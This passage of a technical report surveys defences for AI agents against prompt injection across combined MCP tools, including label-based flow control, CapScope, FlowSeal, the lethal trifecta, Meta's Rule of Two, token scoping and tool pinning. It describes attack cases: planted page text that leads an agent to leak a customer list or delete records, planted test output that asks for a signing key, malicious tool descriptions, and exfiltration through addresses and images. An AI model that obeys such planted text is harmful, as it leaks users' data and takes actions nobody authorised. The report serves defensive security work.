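Fixing the plan in advance had already stopped nearly all the attacks, so the label checks had little left to prevent, and they reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. In the single-request test, the checks ended about 53 per cent of runs by rejecting the plan, usually because it passed a tool's output to a tool that required trusted input. But the test may understate the checks' value. Girrens and Wang point out that its attacks are a weak test of stored data, because most try to redirect the agent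 immediately rather than plant a false value for later use.

### A check on each part of a call

A rule that accepts or rejects a whole tool call is often too coarse. Suppose a coding agent reads the log of a failed automated test, and an outsider can influence what the log contains. The agent needs the name of the failing file from the log, but the log should not affect which tool the agent uses or whether it treats the change as approved.

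Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, checks these parts separately, at the last point before the call takes effect. The software converts the proposed call into a fixed record and makes three checks against it:

- **Fields:** each protected field, such as a recipient or a file path, needs a source with authority over that field.
- **Effect:** content that can change how a system behaves, such as a code change or a database command, needs authorisation for that exact effect.
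- **Invocation:** the call itself needs a permission that the software uses up, so that a log can't trigger a second call.

Untrusted text can enter a protected field only through a typed release. For example, trusted code confirms that a string from the log is a valid path inside the repository, then allows it only in the path field. The agent may also quote the log in a comment, where the text counts only as data.

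In 720 AgentDojo runs and 400 runs on software repositories, Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised field, effect or invocation. The agent safely completed its task in 231 of the 400 repository runs. No call broke the policy in force, but a bad code change in the right file could still pass every check. Somebody also has to classify every field of every consequential tool, since the software rejects calls with unclassified fields.

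### Permissions for each agent

Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, do without data labels. CapScope, their system for coding agents, restricts the agent that reads untrusted text, regardless of what the text contains. It works in four steps:

1. Before the agent reads any file, a model sees only the user's request and the names of the project's files. It predicts which files and commands the task will need.
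2. The software validates the prediction and freezes it as the upper limit for the whole task.
3. When the main agent delegates work, each sub-agent gets only the permissions it needs, within that limit.
4. The software checks every tool call against the permissions of the agent that made it.

In the researchers' example, an attacker plants a message in test output requesting a new signing key in the source code, which would let the attacker forge logins. The sub-agent that runs the tests reads the message but can't edit source files, and the sub-agent that can edit them hasn't read the test output. A single policy for the whole task couldn't separate these permissions, because the task needs both.

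Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope and three less restrictive set-ups on five repair tasks with five places for planted text, running each combination three times. The planted action took effect in 3 of 75 runs with CapScope and in 33 to 47 with the others. CapScope completed 68 of 75 repairs and the others 68 to 72. CapScope therefore reduces utility far less than SPA does, but it also provides far less protection. It doesn't keep data confidential, because an agent that is allowed to read one file and write another can copy between them. Planted text can also lead the agent reading it to misuse any permission it holds.

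The table shows how each of the five designs would handle the supplier's page, which contains a planted request for the customer list. Nobody has tested this case, so the outcomes are inferences from how the systems work. The last row assumes an office version of CapScope.

| Design | Planted request for the customer list | Ordinary email with the notes |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES | The planner never reads it | Allowed if the policy accepts an untrusted body |
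| SAMOS | The gateway blocks the database query | Allowed |
| SPA | The plan contains no such query | Rejected if the email tool requires trusted input |
| Context-to-Execution Integrity | The page has no authority to cause a query | Allowed if the body counts only as data |
| CapScope | The agent that reads the page can't query the database | Allowed if another agent sends it |

### Label creep in a six-call task

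Label creep occurs when restrictive labels spread until the software blocks most of an agent's actions or requires approval for them. It can happen even when no data is malicious. For example, an employee might ask the office assistant to do several unrelated jobs in one session, and want the supplier's delivery terms only as part of the final answer.

| Call | Page read second | Label | Page read last | Label |
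|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check stock | Trusted | Check stock | Trusted |
| 2 | Read supplier's page | Untrusted | Look up an order | Trusted |
| 3 | Look up an order | Untrusted | Correct the order | Trusted |
| 4 | Correct the order | Untrusted | Book a room | Trusted |
| 5 | Book a room | Untrusted | Email the room number | Trusted |
| 6 | Email the room number | Untrusted | Read supplier's page | Untrusted |

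Five of the six calls carry the restrictive label if the assistant reads the page second, but only the read itself does if it reads the page last. The work is the same either way, but the integrity rule lets the assistant correct the order, book the room and send the email only if it reads the page last.

This works only because no other call depends on the page. If the email had to include the delivery terms, the assistant would have to read the page first, and at least two of the six calls would carry the label. A planner also needs information about the labels to choose a good order for the calls. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes PRUDENTIA, a planner that gets each tool's policy from the tool's description and tracks its own context's label, so it can predict which calls the software would block and plan around them.

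### A simulation with many agents

A company can also limit label creep by dividing work among several agents, each with its own context. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, November 2026) simulated this without using a language model. The program generated random tasks, distributed the tool calls among simulated agents and tracked the labels from one agent to the next.

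Some calls introduced a high-sensitivity label. An agent that received labelled material kept the label for the rest of the task, and nothing could remove it. The researchers measured the utility loss as

L(τ, G) = high-sensitivity tool calls / all tool calls

where τ is the task and G is the network of links between agents. A call counts as high-sensitivity if it introduces the label or runs under it. In the six-call example, L is 5/6 with the page read second and 1/6 with the page read last. To separate the effect of the network from that of the task, the researchers also calculated

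L_excess(τ, G) = L(τ, G) − L(τ, G_min)

where G_min links exactly those agents whose calls depend on one another. In any other network, material may have to pass through agents that don't need it, and those agents pick up its label on the way.

Adding agents reduced the loss, because each new context is another compartment. Adding links between agents also reduced it, because material could go straight to its destination. But every link needs monitoring, and a fully connected network of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 links, or 10 for five agents and 190 for twenty. Sparser random networks reduced the loss almost as much with far fewer links.

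Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents lowered the loss in every network. It also widened the gap between most networks and the ideal one, because the ideal network's loss fell even more.

None of these measures eliminated the loss, partly because some calls introduced the label themselves. In the experiments on agent numbers and tool assignment, 10 of the 20 calls did this, so L could not fall below one half. Calls that depend on labelled results raise this minimum in any network. Gregory and colleagues conclude that system design alone can't remove the loss, and that agents also need ways to lower labels.

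The conclusion holds for any system that never removes a label, but the percentages are weak evidence about real agents because the tasks were random and the simulated agents never replanned. L counts calls that carry a label, not calls that the software blocks, and many labelled calls would be harmless.

### Finer labels

Labelling each field of a result separately keeps untrusted text in one field from tainting the others. In an email, for example, the body may be untrusted even though the mail system has verified the sender's address. FIDES labels fields separately, and Girrens and Wang suggest doing the same for SPA.

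The guarantee then depends on many judgements about who controls each field. In one banking task in the FIDES test, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. The software hid the transaction descriptions but treated the amounts as trusted. GPT-4o classified a large payment as suspicious and changed the password. The change broke no policy, but an outsider could have triggered it by sending a large payment, because the sender chooses the amount.

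Another option is to have a sub-agent read the untrusted text and return a labelled answer, as in *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026). The main agent's context takes on that label only if the main agent opens the answer. This protects against label creep until the main agent needs to know what the answer contains. Unlike a quarantined model, the sub-agent may call any tools its own label permits.

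### Labels based on influence

The join includes the label of every message in the context, even if some messages didn't influence the output. If software could tell which messages influenced the output, it could leave out the labels of the rest. Siddiqui and colleagues proposed a method in 2024 in which the software looks for a smaller set of messages that produces a similar response, generates the response again from that set alone, and labels it based on those messages.

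Other systems estimate influence without regenerating the output. *Sightline* (2026) removed 50.0 per cent of label creep on AgentDojo for an agent based on the small open model Qwen3-8B. Its miss rate was 3.9 per cent of episodes. Nearly all the calls that carried out an attack kept the label of the planted text, and none got past the integrity policy.

These are good results, but they come with a weaker guarantee: that untrusted text probably didn't influence a call, rather than that it couldn't have. AgentDojo's attacks are also fixed, so they don't test what would happen if an attacker wrote text to steer the agent while appearing to have little influence.

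Detecting a text's influence doesn't show whether that influence was improper, since some text, such as the supplier's page, should influence the notes. *GIF* (2026) therefore estimates the influence between individual tokens and uses a language model to decide whether to allow the call. The final decision again depends on a model's judgement, which information-flow control was meant to avoid.

### Releasing labelled data

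A system can also change a label deliberately. Endorsement relabels untrusted data as trusted, and declassification adds permitted readers. A person or a fixed rule can authorise the change.

Microsoft gives a policy for a tool that posts to a group chat. The software allows a message if the agent wrote it in a trusted context, or if everyone in the chat may read its contents. Otherwise it asks the user and lists the people who would newly gain access. The list is more informative than a general request for approval, but the guarantee now depends on the user reading it. The policy also weakens confidentiality in a trusted context because it treats any disclosure there as intentional, although a model can disclose something by mistake.

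Some systems also limit what each approval covers. PRUDENTIA lets users endorse untrusted data but has them approve disclosures one call at a time, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the situation. *Agent libOS* (2026) ties each single-use approval to one agent, one destination and one exact piece of content. An attacker can't reuse an approval for a different message, but the system can't control what the recipient does with the data.

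Fixed rules aren't subject to fatigue, as people are, but they can let through more than intended. A rule that accepts untrusted yes-or-no answers limits each answer to one bit, but k answers let whoever wrote an untrusted page choose among as many as 2ᵏ combinations, or 1,024 for ten answers. The policy therefore also needs to limit the number of answers. Typed releases have a similar weakness, since a rule that accepts any valid file path will accept the path of the wrong file.

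Some decisions about release depend on meaning, which a fixed rule can't judge. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, a system that uses a separate model for these decisions. FlowSeal labels records by owner and intercepts every call that writes or shares data. When necessary, the model compares the outgoing text with the protected records, without seeing the conversation in which someone may have tried to manipulate the agent. Across the paper's tests, FlowSeal limited leaks to between 0 and 3.3 per cent of protected items and completed 72.4 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9 per cent for the best alternative. The software guarantees that the comparison takes place, but catching a disguised secret depends on the model's judgement. The tests left out prompt injection, so they don't show how the model would respond to instructions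 addressed to it in the outgoing text.

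## Limiting which tools and permissions meet in one session

The office assistant cannot leak the customer list if it has no connection to the customer database. A company can therefore leave the shared context as it is and limit the tools and permissions available in each session. The supplier's text may still mislead the model, but the model can do less harm.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to three abilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

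- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or images that an attacker can get in front of the model
- a way to communicate with the outside world that can carry data out

He advises users never to combine all three, because nobody can yet make a model reliably ignore planted instructions. He distrusts products that claim to catch 95 per cent of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security.

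One tool can have several of these abilities. An email tool can receive text from strangers, access private messages and send them on. Outside communication is easy to overlook because an agent can leak data through any tool that requests a web address, by writing the data into the address. Willison also counts loading an image or showing the user a link to click as outside communication.

| Tool in the office assistant | Untrusted content | Private data | Outside communication |
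|---|---|---|---|
| Web reader | Yes | No | Yes, if the model chooses the addresses |
| Customer database | Possibly, in fields that customers fill in | Yes | No |
| Email tool (sending only) | No | No | Yes |

To protect the customer list, the company should remove the database from the session. The employee asked only for a summary and an email, so the assistant can do the task without it. Removing the email tool instead would stop the assistant from sending the email, and customers' names could still leak, because the planted line could make the assistant open a web address on the supplier's site that contains them. To prevent that, the company would also have to limit the web reader to addresses from the employee or another trusted source.

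### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapts the trifecta into a design rule and widens two of its parts. The three properties are:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state (for example, by deleting a record) or communicate externally.

Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in one session. An agent that needs all three in the same context window should act only under supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta gives an example of each permitted pair.

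| Pair | Example | Limit on the missing property |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Travel assistant that searches the web and holds the user's details | A person confirms each action, and the agent visits only addresses from trusted sources |
| A and C | Research assistant that fills in forms on any website | The browser runs in a sandbox without the user's logins |
| B and C | Coding agent that can change a company's live systems | Software filters everything the agent reads by author |

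Without the database, the office assistant seems to fit the research assistant's pattern. But sending the new delivery terms to every affected customer requires the web reader, the database and the email tool.

Meta allows an agent to switch pairs during a session if the switch breaks the chain from untrusted input to harmful action. The assistant could read the supplier's page first, and the software would permanently disable the web reader and the email tool before connecting the database. A planted line could no longer cause the customer list to be sent anywhere, but it could still distort the assistant's choice of customers. A person would have to check that choice and approve the mailing.

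A fresh session would help only if it didn't contain the supplier's text. If the employee pasted the assistant's notes into it, they would also paste any planted line in those notes.

### Damage without theft

Suppose the assistant can open only web addresses that the employee supplies, has no email tool, and can change records in the customer database. The supplier's page contains an instruction to delete the records of customers who complained about late deliveries. Willison's rule of avoiding the trifecta does not prevent this attack, because the rule addresses data theft and no data leaves the company.

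The Rule of Two covers the deletion, because the assistant reads untrusted text, has access to a sensitive system and can change its contents. To comply, the company would have to make the database connection read-only or require approval for every change.

The Rule of Two depends on how people classify their tools. If the assistant has only the web reader and the email tool, a company might count it as having A and C but not B. A malicious web page could still make it send a false notice in the employee's name. Meta lists phishing messages to a user's friends among the harms of injection, so it seems safer to count the employee's email account as a sensitive system, which gives the assistant all three properties.

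Tool descriptions are also easy to leave out of the count. In Invariant Labs' email experiment, the agent fetched no outside content, so a company might have classified it as having only B and C. But the addition tool's malicious description was an untrusted input.

Meta says the rule does not cover agents' mistakes or lesser harms such as false information in an answer. It also would not prevent a vendor's stray "always answer in English" instruction from changing an employee's email.

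### Loading only the tools a task needs

If the host does not load a tool, the tool's description cannot contaminate the session, and hostile text cannot make the agent call it. Loading fewer tools therefore protects against hostile text in both tool descriptions and tool results. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, describes how GitHub limits tools and permissions in its own automated agent workflows. The MCP server runs in read-only mode, a separate job with its own permissions makes any changes, and a gateway controls which tools the agent can see.

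Read-only mode on GitHub's server would have prevented the leak in the Pac-Man demonstration, because the agent could not have used the server to open a pull request. According to the Model Context Protocol maintainers, about 17 per cent of the server's users turn this mode on.

The tools that remain can still contaminate one another. In Zhang and colleagues' refund case, the attacker needed only the refund tool, which the task required. It also matters who chooses the tools. A persuasive description cannot change an administrator's fixed list, but Li and colleagues got their malicious helper past a model-based filter by describing it as necessary.

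### Narrow credentials

An access token is a credential that gives its holder specific permissions on a server. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server to accept only tokens issued for its own use and forbids it from passing a client's token to another service. The web reader's vendor therefore can't use the token it receives to log in to the customer database.

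Using a separate token for each server does not stop contamination, because the agent holds a valid token for each one. When the supplier's page makes the assistant query the database, the host sends the database's token with the call. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the general point that a valid credential does not establish which specific actions somebody has authorised.

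Narrow permissions do limit the damage from such a call. With a token for the Pac-Man repository alone, Claude could not have read the owner's private projects. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends acquiring permissions gradually:

1. The client starts with a token for low-risk operations, such as listing and reading.
2. When the agent attempts something more sensitive, the server refuses and names the permission required.
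3. The client requests that permission along with those it already had.
4. If the user agrees, the client receives a broader token and retries the call.

Some compromises in the guidance also widen access. It recommends that servers request related permissions together so that users see fewer prompts. If the server's first refusal doesn't name a permission, the client requests every permission the server offers. Permissions also accumulate, so a token can grant much more access at the end of a long session than at the beginning. Hostile text could trigger the call that leads to a permission request, and the user would then have to recognise that the task didn't need the extra access.

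### Restricted destinations

If the email tool can send only to addresses inside the company, a planted line can't make the agent email the customer list to the supplier, whether the line arrived in a tool description or a tool result. Ordinary software has to enforce this restriction, because the model would weigh a sentence in the system prompt against the other text in its context and might not follow it.

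In *MCP Pitfall Lab*, Hao and Tan (2026) list free-form recipient fields and the lack of checks on the server among six common developer mistakes. They tested email, document and cryptocurrency workflows on four models. They counted a run as a successful attack only if the log linked the hostile input to a forbidden outcome, such as private text reaching an attacker's address.

| Entry point | Attack success rate |
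|---|---|
| Altered tool descriptions or schemas | 22.6% |
| Malicious server | 34.5% |
| Instructions or values hidden in an image | 38.7% |
| All 2,579 runs | 31.9% |

In one case, an attacker's address in an image became the destination of a later tool call. After the researchers hardened the server, it blocked that destination. Across the three workflows, their automatic review found 27 mistakes before hardening and 16 after. These counts cover missing safeguards and don't measure how often attacks succeeded after hardening.

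Hao and Tan reviewed each server's descriptions, schemas and safeguards without running the tools. They could detect four of the six mistakes this way, but they needed logs of actual runs to find one tool's output being forwarded into another. A company that approves servers one at a time from their documentation could therefore miss the most important cross-tool flow.

Restricting destinations also leaves some harmful calls possible. The assistant could send false notes to the right colleague or refund the wrong amount to the right customer. Outsiders may be able to read a permitted destination. In the GitHub attack, the private details went to the user's own public repository, which many companies would have approved as a destination.

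### Pinned descriptions

Pinning protects against tool descriptions that change after approval. The host saves the approved description and schema and compares them with what the server sends on later connections. If either differs, the host withholds the new version until someone approves it.

Trail of Bits offers mcp-context-protector, a program that sits in front of a server and uses trust on first use: it accepts the first version of the server's tool definitions as the reference and requires manual approval for changes. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specification also has the gateway compare tool schemas with a saved baseline and grade changes by severity. If one of the gateway's components fails, the gateway must refuse the operation.

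Without such an addition, users may never learn of a change. The security consultant Christian Schneider cites a 2025 finding by Elastic Security Labs that most MCP clients do not ask users to approve a tool again when its description changes.

Pinning does not protect against a description that was malicious from the start. It would not stop Li and colleagues' helper tools, whose descriptions looked harmless and never needed to change. It also does not check tool results, and the web reader's description stays the same whatever the supplier puts on its page. A company therefore has to review the first version of each description, and the reviewer should read it alongside the descriptions of the other tools it might affect.

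### User approval

Having a person check each consequential call is in principle the broadest of these controls, because it can stop contamination from any source, including planted memories. But it depends on the person seeing the relevant argument in the call and knowing what it should be.

The evidence on how people behave is mostly indirect, and none of it measures how often users catch altered arguments. Invariant Labs' demonstrations, described earlier, involved a dialog that hid the stolen text and an application in which many users choose to always allow a tool. Meta lists a user "blindly confirming" a warning as one way a design that follows the Rule of Two can still fail. The Model Context Protocol maintainers say that developers of autonomous agents regard confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxing. These accounts make habitual approval plausible but don't show how common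 it is or whether a better dialog would reduce it.

Users might pay more attention to approval prompts if they saw fewer of them, so a host could skip approval for tools that only read. MCP provides a "read-only" annotation for this purpose. But the web reader is read-only, and it can still bring in hostile text and send data out in a web address. A careful host would also have to consider a second annotation, which marks tools that interact with outside parties. As of March 2026, no MCP client displayed annotations in its approval prompts, so users got no warning that a session combined a web reader with private data.

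The July 2026 release of MCP lets a tool's server pause a call to ask the user for confirmation. The server returns a question, and the client repeats the call with the user's answer attached. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this before running a query that would delete data (Model Context Protocol maintainers, 2026). An email server could likewise ask the user to confirm any recipient outside the company, even if the host had stopped asking. The user still has to notice a wrong address, and a malicious server could use the same feature to ask misleading questions.

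### What the July 2026 specification requires

The specification of 28 July 2026 marks requirements with "must" and recommendations with "should". Most of the measures that would limit contamination are recommendations for the host or its client, the part of the host that communicates with one server.

| Measure | Responsible party | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Validate tool inputs and control access | Server | Required |
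| Limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs | Server | Required |
| Accept only tokens issued for this server | Server | Required |
| Distrust tool annotations unless the server is trusted | Client | Required |
| Let a person refuse tool calls | Application | Recommended |
| Show arguments to the user before a call | Client | Recommended |
| Check results before passing them to the model | Client | Recommended |
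| Log tool use for later review | Client | Recommended |

The specification's tools section does not define what a server should remove, although the requirement to sanitise outputs looks like the most direct protection. A non-malicious web-reading server can't reliably distinguish a planted instruction from the rest of a page, and a malicious server would ignore the rule. The section also lets hosts accept a changed tool description without new approval from the user. The client may receive a notification of the change, but the notification doesn't let the user reject it.

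The Model Context Protocol's boundary between servers limits what each server can read but not what it adds to the context. Its *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for combining context from all its clients, but sets no rule for how one server's text may affect calls to another.

The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which lists revisions since November 2025, includes no new rule limiting which tools and permissions can be combined in one session. Some of the changes affect contamination indirectly. One deprecates sampling, the feature that lets a server request text from the host's model. Developers of new software should avoid it, although it will keep working for at least twelve months.

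The release also removes sessions from the protocol, so a server with a shopping cart now relies on the model to pass the cart's identifier in each call. The Model Context Protocol maintainers prefer this because the model can see the identifier, but other text in the context can then influence which identifier the model passes. Under the security guidance, a server that uses authorisation must not accept an identifier as proof of identity, and it should check that the identifier belongs to the user. That check stops an outsider from using someone else's cart, but if the user had two carts, it would not catch planted text that made the agent use the wrong one.

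The protocol also does not provide isolation on the user's machine. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* notes that the standard connection to a local server is not a sandbox and that whoever deploys the server must enforce any isolation. The security company Akamai concluded before the release that the new version removes several old weaknesses, such as session hijacking, but leaves developers to build critical security boundaries themselves.

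The Model Context Protocol security guidance covers stolen tokens, malicious login addresses and unsafe local programs at length, but it has no section on how one tool's text can change the way another is used. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) names shared context as a risk. It warns that overlapping context windows can "leak, blend, or misalign across tasks", and that fixes at individual interfaces will not be enough.

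### Tools offered by websites

WebMCP lets a website offer tools to an agent that visits it. Montti (2026), in *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns*, reported in June that, according to guidance for Google's Chrome browser, attackers can manipulate agents through the tools that the agents are built to trust.

If the supplier's site used WebMCP to offer the office assistant a tool for looking up delivery terms, the supplier would write that tool's description as well as the page. The description could then affect how the assistant uses its email tool, even if the assistant never called the lookup tool.

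Some of the controls for installed servers would work better here than others. A host could load tools only from sites on an approved list, and it could visit other sites in a browser without the employee's logins, as Meta's research assistant does. Pinning would be harder because an agent may visit a site only once, which leaves no earlier version to compare, and because a script on the page can change the tools during the visit.

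### The dispute over free combination

One design principle of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is that servers should be "highly composable", so that users can combine them without special work. The office assistant is useful because its web reader and email tool work together, although different organisations built them. Demand for such combinations is high. MCP's maintainers report close to half a billion downloads a month of its main developer kits.

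Willison objects that MCP encourages people to mix tools from different sources without understanding what the combination allows. When researchers found leaks in finished products, the vendors usually fixed them by closing the channel that let data out. No vendor can do this for tools that a user has combined, because each vendor controls only its own.

The Model Context Protocol maintainers accept much of this criticism. They describe risk as "a property of the session, not of any single server", and acknowledge that MCP makes a dangerous chain easier to assemble. They also point out that the danger doesn't depend on MCP. Researchers built one such chain from a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool that runs code. An agent with unrestricted command-line access built into its host would be just as exposed.

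A protocol could help without forbidding combinations if each tool declared whether it reads private data, returns untrusted content or sends data out. A host could then detect when a session was about to combine all three. Meta suggests that tool calls carry a Rule of Two declaration for this. In March 2026, five proposals for new annotations or related features were open, including one on trust and sensitivity written by people at GitHub and OpenAI. The Model Context Protocol group working on annotations still lists two open questions: whether tool results should carry annotations, and how annotations should relate to trust and human approval.

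Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, questioned how a client could use a label that it can't trust. A malicious server can label itself harmless. Labels would therefore help most with combinations of honestly labeled tools, such as those in the GitHub attack and the office assistant. For unknown servers, the host would have to assume the worst, which is already the default when a tool has no annotations.

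Both sides agree that combining tools creates the risk, and they differ mainly over whether the protocol or the host should limit it. The protocol can't specify which combinations are acceptable, because that depends on the task and on how much the user trusts each supplier. But leaving this to hosts works only if they check combinations, and most still treat any server the user has installed as trusted.
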